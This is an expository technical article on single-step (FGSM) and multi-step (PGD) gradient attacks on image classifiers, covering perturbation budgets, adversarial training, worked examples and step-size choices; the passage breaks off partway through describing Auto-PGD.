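# Single-step and multi-step gradient attacks on image classifiers

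## Small pixel changes that fool an image classifier

A gradient attack alters an image, by an amount a person would hardly notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether a slightly brighter or darker value would push the network towards a mistake, then changes the pixel that way. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this calculation once and takes one full-size step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and repeats the calculation before each. PGD takes more computation and usually fools the network more often, though the difference varies greatly between networks.

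Szegedy and colleagues first observed in a 2013 paper that small pixel changes can fool deep networks. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that the network labels an airliner after someone adds a faint speckle, invisible to the eye. The speckle looks like random noise, but random noise rarely changes the label, so the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, point out that deliberately altered images cause errors far more often than noisy ones do, even when the noise is much stronger.

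### Scores, loss and two gradients

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value runs from 0 to 255. (Many authors divide everything by 255, so that the range becomes 0 to 1. This is why so many quantities in the field look like "8/255".)

A classifier is a function that turns this list, $x$, into one score for each class it can name: cat, truck, frog and so on. The class with the highest score is the answer. What the function does with the pixels depends on its weights, written $\theta$, which are the numbers, often many millions of them, that training adjusts. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

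$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose true label is $y$. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss only partly determines whether the network's answer is correct. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, because the true class has more than half the probability. A loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one, because the true class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between these values, whether the answer is correct depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

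Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, with the images held fixed, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 entries for the small image above. An entry of +0.5 means that raising that pixel value by a tiny amount $h$ raises the loss by about $0.5h$. If the entry is negative, the attacker should lower the pixel value instead. The change must be tiny because the gradient is exact only at the image where the attacker computed it, and it may poorly predict how the loss changes even a short distance away.

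One forward pass and one backward pass compute all 3,072 entries of the gradient. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get the scores and the loss. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the pixels. Without it, the attacker would have to change each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network after each change.

### The budget and the attacker

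Some limit on the change is necessary, or the attacker could simply replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, the most that any one pixel value may change. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Every value may move at once, independently of the others, so the allowed images fill a box around the original: very narrow along each axis, but with 3,072 axes. Mathematicians call this an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An adversarial example is an image inside the box that the model misclassifies. (Usage varies a little. Kurakin and colleagues apply the word "adversarial" to any image that comes out of an attack, whether or not it fools the network.)

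The box only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person, and a careless choice of $\varepsilon$ makes it meaningless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.7 of the full pixel range. An attacker who can move every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, which nobody can classify, so the reported 70% could only mean that the earlier paper's attack was weak. Other limits include a cap on the total (Euclidean) distance from the original or a small rotation of the whole picture, but most comparisons of FGSM with PGD use the box.

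The attacker in these comparisons knows all the network's weights and the image's true label. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Kolter and Mądry, explains that this is because the defender chooses the weights first and the attacker then chooses a change to suit them. A defence that holds up under these conditions doesn't depend on secrecy. Attackers who lack the weights can use other methods, such as the transfer attack, in which they compute the adversarial example on their own network and try it on the target.

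Put together, the attacker's task is a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image. FGSM and PGD both approximately solve this problem, with the same box constraint and loss.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attacker could maximize it exactly by moving each pixel value to the edge of the box that matches the sign of its gradient entry. But the loss of a deep network is not linear, because the network consists largely of units (ReLUs) that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. As the image moves across the box, these units switch on and off, and the slope of the loss changes with each switch. The loss therefore has many separate peaks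 inside the box, and the gradient gives only the slope at the current image.

An integer-programming solver can in principle find the maximum loss exactly if each unit's on-or-off state is written as a yes-or-no variable. This takes about as many variables as the network has hidden units, and a new problem for each image, which is far too slow for training according to the tutorial. Another approach replaces the network with a simpler, looser approximation and gives a provable upper bound on the true maximum. Gradient search takes the least computation. It finds an actual image in the box, and the loss on that image is a lower bound on the true maximum, but the method doesn't show how much higher the maximum is.

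This has a consequence for every accuracy figure in the field. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. When the attack succeeds on an image, the matter is settled, because there is the adversarial example. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example in the box, or there may be one that the attack missed. So

$$\text{accuracy in the worst case} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under any particular attack}$$

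and a better attack can only move the estimate down, towards the truth. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 network (the dataset is described below) that was correct on 87.3% of unaltered test images. Under FGSM its accuracy was 56.1%, under PGD with 7 steps 50.0%, and under PGD with 20 steps 45.8%. The weights and the budget were the same each time. None of these numbers is "the" robustness of the network; 45.8% is merely the least optimistic of the three.

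To make results comparable, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them as two variants of PGD with different loss functions, FAB, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method gave 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, listed four published defences with robust accuracy of 1.35% or lower in a version from about the end of 2020. AutoAttack accuracy is still an upper bound on robust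 accuracy, though a tighter one than most.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked versions of its own training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote it as one formula with the attacker's problem inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

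Adversarial training has an inner part, the attack, and an outer part, which is ordinary training with a different loss. The outer part minimizes the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over images and labels. In practice, each training step attacks every image in a batch using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to be rerun at every step because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

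Adjusting the weights requires the gradient of a maximum. Under Danskin's theorem, one can compute it by finding the $\delta$ that attains the maximum, then differentiating the loss at that point as though $\delta$ were a constant. The theorem assumes that one has found the true maximum and that the loss is smooth. Neither holds for a deep network, so the theorem does not guarantee that this method will work. Still, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The tutorial adds that, in practice, the procedure works better when the inner attack is better.

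The same tutorial includes a small example on handwritten digits, in which the attack can change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the full range. After ordinary training, a small network misclassified 1.1% of the clean test images and 71% of them after a 20-step PGD attack. After adversarial training with that attack, it misclassified 0.9% of the clean images and 2.8% of the attacked ones. The slight gain on clean images is peculiar to this easy dataset; on others, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Because the attack runs inside the training loop, using a one-step attack saves computation, but such training can work well for a while and then suddenly collapse, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

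### Counting the cost

Running times depend on the hardware, so the fairest unit of cost is one gradient, meaning one forward pass and one backward pass for one image. FGSM costs one gradient. PGD with $k$ steps, written PGD-$k$, costs $k$, and if the attacker runs it from $r$ different starting points it costs $k \times r$. (A final forward pass, to check whether the attack worked, is usually left out of the count.)

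Training computation can also be counted in gradients per image. An ordinary training step uses one, to adjust the weights. Adversarial training with FGSM uses two, one for the attack and one for the weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7, which uses seven for the attack and one for the weights. Those six extra gradients per image, on every pass through the data, are why it matters whether a one-step attack is good enough.

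### Three datasets and their usual budgets

Nearly all the measurements come from three labelled image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as ships, dogs and lorries. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. The table gives the usual budgets and an example of an attack's effect on an undefended network.

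| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 of the full range | 99.2% | 6.4% (FGSM) | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% (AutoAttack) | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 2/255 to 16/255 | 78.3% | 23.3% at 2/255, 0.7% at 16/255 (multi-step) | Kurakin and colleagues |

The rows use different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so a digit stays legible when each pixel shifts by 0.3. On ImageNet, a change of 2 in 255 is enough to make most of the network's answers wrong.

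Much of the research on single-step and multi-step attacks uses CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 defended models RobustBench lists for this setting have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack. The best model, a very large network modified after training by the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), reaches 75.28%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports about 50% for a ResNet-18, a far smaller network, trained with a single-step method.

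## The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM as a fast replacement for the slow general-purpose optimizer that Szegedy's group had used a year earlier. FGSM treats the loss as linear throughout the box. Under this approximation, the attacker's maximization has an exact solution that takes one gradient to compute.

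Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient at the clean image. The linear approximation of the loss is

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Each $\delta_i$ appears in one term and has its own limit, which means the attacker can choose them one at a time. The product $g_i \delta_i$ can never exceed $\varepsilon |g_i|$. It reaches that value when $\delta_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ for a positive gradient entry and $-\varepsilon$ for a negative one. Doing this for every pixel value gives FGSM:

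$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big), \qquad \text{predicted gain in loss} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

(In practice the attacker also clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 255.)

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with an entry of 0.5 and another with an entry of 0.001 both move by the full $\varepsilon$. Because the box limits each value separately, moving the second value adds a little to the loss without reducing how far the others can move. Under a limit on total Euclidean distance, changing one value would leave less room to change the others, and the best step would follow the gradient itself.

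FGSM is exact if the loss is linear. It is also exact for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss is nonlinear but always rises as a linear score for the true class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of those perturbed by FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 of the full pixel range.

### How small changes add up

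Suppose a linear score has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, or about 0.031, each input can shift the score by only 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 0.00063. If the attacker matches every sign to its weight, all the shifts point the same way and the total is

$$3{,}072 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.93$$

In logistic regression, a shift of 1.93 against the true class lowers its probability from 80% to 37%, enough to change the answer.

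If each input instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the shifts cancel. Their total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.00063 \approx 0.035$, and a shift of that size lowers the probability from 80% to only about 79%. The attacker's change alters every pixel by the same amount as the random change but has about 55 times the effect. This ratio is the square root of 3,072, and it grows with the size of the image. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is about 388.

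Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget $\varepsilon$ doesn't, so even a simple linear classifier has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

### Are neural networks "too linear"?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Some researchers had guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Designers favour units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues believed this near-linearity also makes the networks vulnerable to an attack designed for a linear model.

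The evidence was that FGSM worked on nonlinear networks. On MNIST, again with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, giving its answers on them an average probability of 97.6%. A shallow softmax classifier, with no hidden layer, misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 images were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget isn't comparable with the usual 8/255.

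"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also moves an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction by increasing $\varepsilon$. The score for each of the ten digits changed in a nearly piecewise linear way, and the image was misclassified over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as maxout networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM images cut a maxout network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because the network was trained and tested on the same attack, this result is weak evidence that it would resist other attacks.

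All this is consistent with the linear explanation but doesn't establish it, because FGSM succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, even if it didn't rise linearly along the way.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet wherever a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds all of these switches along a line between two images, so they could count the pieces between a test image and its FGSM version. There would be only one piece if the linear explanation were literally true, but they found many. For normally trained networks, the median image had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction as in a random direction. For about a quarter of the images, the FGSM direction had slightly fewer or about the same number. In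 one example from their poster, the density was 212.60 in the FGSM direction and 129.46 in a random direction.

A count of pieces is weak evidence by itself, because a line with hundreds of tiny bends can still be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation requires only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients on the path to the FGSM image. The average error was over 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation is poor.

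That result is harder to dismiss, but the gradient can change that much without pointing the wrong way. If it grew to 3.5 times its original size along the line, the error would be 250% and every one of FGSM's signs would still be right. The attacker needs the many small pushes to add up to a rise in the loss. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured something closer to this by taking a small adversarial step and comparing the change in the network's scores with the change that the linear approximation predicts. The two were close. The scores were less linear in the gradient direction than in random ones, as Sotoudeh and Thakur had found, and the deviations grew with distance.

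The attacker also doesn't need to get many more than half of the signs right. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the changes that a one-step and a multi-step attack make to the same images on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network. The cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, they would have agreed on the sign for about 56.5% of the values, compared with 50% by chance. In the linear example above, getting 56.5% of the signs right would still shift the score by 0.25, about seven standard deviations of random noise.

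There is also some theoretical support for one-step attacks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) covers networks with one hidden layer, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to deeper ones. Both concern untrained networks with random weights, so they show that one step can work on a non-linear network, but not that it will work on a trained one.

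I think the part of the claim that survives is the arithmetic.

Small changes to thousands of inputs add up, and on an undefended network one gradient is usually enough to choose their signs well. The claim that linearity causes this weakness has less support. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so the more robust networks were more linear. A linear function is easy to attack only when its slopes are large.

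### Why a larger budget may not help

With FGSM, a larger $\varepsilon$ can make the attack less effective, because the step always has the full length $\varepsilon$. It can't hurt an attacker who searches the whole box, because the larger box contains the smaller one. On ImageNet, a larger $\varepsilon$ hardly helped FGSM. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), the documentation for a library of attack code, states the expectation that it makes misclassification more likely. Kurakin and colleagues found that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for every $\varepsilon$ from 2/255 to 32/255, a sixteenfold increase. One of their undefended networks had an accuracy of 40.7% at 2/255 and 36.7% at 16/255.

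The reason is overshoot. Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, the loss at first rises by 0.5 for each pixel level (1/255), but this slope falls by 0.1 with every level. After $t$ levels the gain is

$$0.5\,t - 0.05\,t^2$$

The gain peaks at 1.25 after five levels. At eight levels the linear approximation predicts a gain of 4, but the actual gain is 0.8, and after ten levels the loss has returned to its starting value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 would have increased the loss more by stopping at 5/255.

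A shorter step doesn't always solve the problem, because the best direction for one pixel can depend on how the others change. Suppose two pixel values change by $a$ and $b$, in units of $\varepsilon$, and the loss changes by $a + b - 3ab$. At the clean image both gradient entries are +1, so FGSM raises both values by $\varepsilon$ and the loss falls by 1. A step of any size in the FGSM direction increases the loss by at most 1/3, while raising one value by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ increases it by 3.

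FGSM succeeds more often at very large budgets because the change destroys the image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to 32/255 and then fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255, where people can't recognize the image either.

### Other one-step attacks

FGSM pushes the image away from its true class without choosing a new one. ImageNet has many similar classes, so the result may be a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class attack instead pushes the image towards the class $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability:

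$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, computed as though $y_{LL}$ were the correct label. Not using the true label avoids label leaking, where a network learns to infer the label from the pattern the attack leaves. The image still counts as misclassified if the network assigns it to a wrong class other than $y_{LL}$.

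FGSM also overshoots. Kurakin and colleagues found that an undefended network's accuracy under the attack was 30.8% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. The rise at 16/255 can't be real robustness, since every image that fooled the network at 8/255 is also within the larger limit. They also tested a version of FGSM that targets a randomly chosen class, and one that replaces the true label with the network's own prediction. The second version is identical to FGSM whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly.

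Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the gradient. The attacker first moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$ at random, computes the gradient at the resulting image $x'$, and spends the rest of the budget along its sign:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\text{random noise}), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

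This still requires one gradient computation. It would weaken the attack on a linear model, because with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ half of the budget goes to noise, and the shift of 1.93 in the earlier example drops to about 0.96. But it helped on real networks. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for three undefended networks, with $\varepsilon$ = 16/256 and the least-likely class as the target.

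| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is less smooth very close to the clean image, so a gradient computed slightly away from it gives a better direction for the attack. The gradient step is also only half as long, which would reduce overshoot, and these figures don't separate the two effects. On all three networks, a second gradient helped more than the random step.

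Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, use a different random start, which they designed for adversarial training. They draw each pixel value's starting change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, take a gradient step, and clip the result back into the box. With a step of length $\varepsilon$, only half of the values reach the edge of the box on average. For example, with a budget of 8/255, a value that starts at −4/255 and moves up by 8/255 ends at +4/255. Wong and colleagues therefore lengthen the step to 1.25$\varepsilon$, or 10/255, which raises the share to five-eighths.

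## Projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack

FGSM goes wrong when the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss at the far side of the box. PGD relies on each gradient only for a short distance. Besides the budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker picks a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $k$ and a starting point. A run then goes as follows:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point in the box (each pixel value plus its own random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$).
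2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value, put it back on the nearer edge of the box.
5. If a value is below 0 or above 255, put it back to that limit.
6. Return to line 2 until the run has taken $k$ steps.

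In symbols, lines 2 to 5 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it. For a box this only means clipping each value separately, so it costs almost nothing. Take a pixel value of 100 with $\varepsilon$ = 8 and $\alpha$ = 2, and suppose the random start puts it at 103. If its gradient entry stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 108, because 109 is outside the box. It stays at 108 until the entry changes sign, and then drops to 106. A pixel value that starts at 250 can range only from 242 to 255. (The word "descent" is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends the negative of the loss.)

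Each step is a small FGSM step, the best move for a linear loss inside a box of half-width $\alpha$. The advantage over FGSM comes entirely from recomputing the gradient at each step. If the attacker started at the clean image and reused the first gradient at every step, each pixel value would move to the same edge as under FGSM, and $k$ steps would produce the FGSM image.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2016 as the basic iterative method. They started at the clean image and moved each value by one pixel level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ in pixel levels, which gives 10 steps at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. They also used the same iterative procedure for the least-likely-class attack.

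A year later, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the loop is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimization under constraints, and they started it at random points to explore the box. For a few test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points each. The runs ended at many different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the box but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does.

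Many authors still call both versions PGD, but *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses that name only for the version with a random start and calls the version without one I-FGSM.

### Choosing the step size

In $k$ steps from the clean image, a pixel value can change by at most $k\alpha$, so the attack can use the full budget only if $k\alpha$ is at least $\varepsilon$. For example, ten steps of 0.5/255 can change a value by at most 5/255, which leaves 3/255 of an 8/255 budget unused.

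The total step length, $k\alpha$, should also exceed $\varepsilon$ by some margin. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) sets $\alpha = \varepsilon/k$, which makes the total exactly $\varepsilon$. The run then never leaves the box, so it needs no clipping to the budget, but a pixel value reaches the edge only if its gradient entry never changes sign. With ten steps, a single step in the opposite direction reduces the final change to $0.8\varepsilon$.

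A random start further increases the total step length required, because a value that begins at one edge of its allowed range may need to cross to the other, a distance of $2\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a total of 14/255, where a full crossing takes 16/255. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, where a crossing takes 0.6. Their runs therefore couldn't reach every corner from every start. One common rule, $\alpha = 2.5\varepsilon/k$, gives a total of $2.5\varepsilon$ over $k$ steps, which is enough for a full crossing. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses a typical current setting of 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from a random start, a total of $5\varepsilon$.

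If $\alpha$ is too large, each step jumps over places where the gradient changes sign, as FGSM does. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, every value with a nonzero gradient entry lands on an edge of the box at every step, so the attack never tries the values in between. A very small $\alpha$ follows the slope closely but needs many more gradient computations to raise the loss much, and the final loss may be no higher. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest sizes, and the smallest sizes did no better in the end.

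### A worked example with two pixels

The two-pixel loss on which FGSM failed earlier is small enough to follow by hand. Call the two changes $u$ and $v$, measured in units of $\varepsilon$, so that the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction and the clean image is at (0, 0). The loss and its gradient are

$$L(u,v) = u + v - 3uv, \qquad \nabla L = (1 - 3v, \; 1 - 3u)$$

Raising $u$ increases the loss when $v$ is below 1/3 and decreases it when $v$ is above 1/3, and the same holds with $u$ and $v$ swapped. As before, FGSM jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the loss falls from 0 to −1.

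Smaller steps don't help if the run starts from exactly the same point. With $\alpha$ = 0.25, the run goes to (0.25, 0.25) and then (0.5, 0.5). Both gradient entries are now negative, so it returns to (0.25, 0.25) and keeps alternating between these two points forever. They lie on either side of (1/3, 1/3), a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. The run never moves in those directions because $u$ and $v$ start equal, get equal gradients and stay equal.

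A slight nudge is enough to separate them. From (0.1, 0), again with $\alpha$ = 0.25, the run goes like this:

| Step | Point (u, v) | Gradient signs there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.1, 0) | +, + | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.25) | +, − | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | +, − | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.85, −0.25) | +, − | 1.24 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | +, − | 2.00 |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | +, − | 2.50 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | +, − | 3.00 |

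The first step goes in FGSM's direction. But $u$ passes 1/3 before $v$ does, which turns the gradient entry for $v$ negative, and from then on the two values move apart. The run ends at the highest loss in the box. A single full-size step from (0.1, 0), where both gradient entries are also positive, still lands at (1, 1). Further full-size steps alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this example, the attacker needs both to recompute the gradient and to take shorter steps.

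A second maximum at (−1, 1) also has a loss of 3, and a run from (0, 0.1) ends there. On the line between the two maxima, the loss falls to 0 at the clean image. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a larger scale in real networks, where the maxima were far apart and had similar losses, with a lower loss on the line between them. If all maxima have about the same loss, it hardly matters which one a run reaches, and a single random start may be enough. An attacker can also run PGD from several random starts and keep any successful result.

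### Runs that go in circles

An attack with a random start can still end in a cycle. From (0.2, 0.1) with $\alpha$ = 0.25, the example moves to (0.45, 0.35), where both values are above 1/3, and then back to (0.2, 0.1). About 12% of random starts in this box end in such a cycle at this step size, and the share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\alpha$.

The same thing happens in real networks. Once its starting point is set, PGD with a fixed step size is deterministic, so if it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same steps forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) checked for repeated images in runs of up to 1,000 steps against networks trained to resist attacks. On four of the five ImageNet networks, stopping at the first repeat avoided about 90% of the gradient computations and gave exactly the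 same robust accuracy. On two CIFAR-100 networks it avoided less than 2%, so cycles there were rare or formed very late.

Doldo and colleagues observed cycles on the boundary of the box, not inside it as in the two-pixel example. They think a peak just outside the box usually causes these cycles. The gradient keeps pointing towards the peak, the projection keeps returning the image to the edge, and the fixed step carries the image back and forth past the best point on that edge.

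Momentum is one remedy. The attacker keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the sum of the absolute entries gives every gradient the same weight, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total survives each step. With $\mu$ = 0 this is the basic iterative method again. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced it to steady the direction and to escape poor local maxima. (It also helps when the attacker wants to use the images against another network.)

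In the two-pixel example, take $\mu$ = 1 and start at (0.2, 0.1), where plain PGD cycles. The first scaled gradient is (0.64, 0.36), and the run moves to (0.45, 0.35) as before. The scaled gradient there is (−0.125, −0.875), and adding the first gradient gives a total of (0.51, −0.51). The first gradient outweighs the second for $u$ but not for $v$, so the two values move apart, and the run reaches (1, −1) at its seventh step. Momentum doesn't help from exactly (0, 0), because the two entries of the total are always equal.

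*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) instead makes the step size random. At every step, each pixel value gets its own step length, drawn uniformly between 0 and $2a$, averaging $a$. This removes the symmetry even at (0, 0). With $a$ = 0.25, the first two lengths might be 0.4 and 0.1. The run then lands at (0.4, 0.1), where the gradient's signs already differ, and can climb to (1, −1). A run with fresh random lengths is also very unlikely to repeat itself exactly.

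On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of WITCHcraft left a robust accuracy of 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 steps of PGD. WITCHcraft, whose random steps require no extra gradients, thus lowered accuracy by about one point more. At 100 steps the figures were 45.20% and 45.29%, a difference of nine images in 10,000. The advantage held up better on MNIST, where 500 steps of WITCHcraft left 91.00% and 500 steps of PGD left 91.91%. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning PGD's fixed step size improved it on CIFAR-10, so part of the 20-step gain may reflect a poor step size in the baseline.

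### Auto-PGD

Having to tune an attack's step size is a problem when researchers use the attack to judge a defence. The best step size differs between networks, and researchers who evaluate their own defence have little incentive to search for it. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose its step size during the run, so the attacker sets only the number of steps.

It begins with $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, which lets it explore the box in large jumps, and it checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the checks grow more frequent towards the end. At each check, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these holds:

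- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the best loss so far hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size didn't change at that check.

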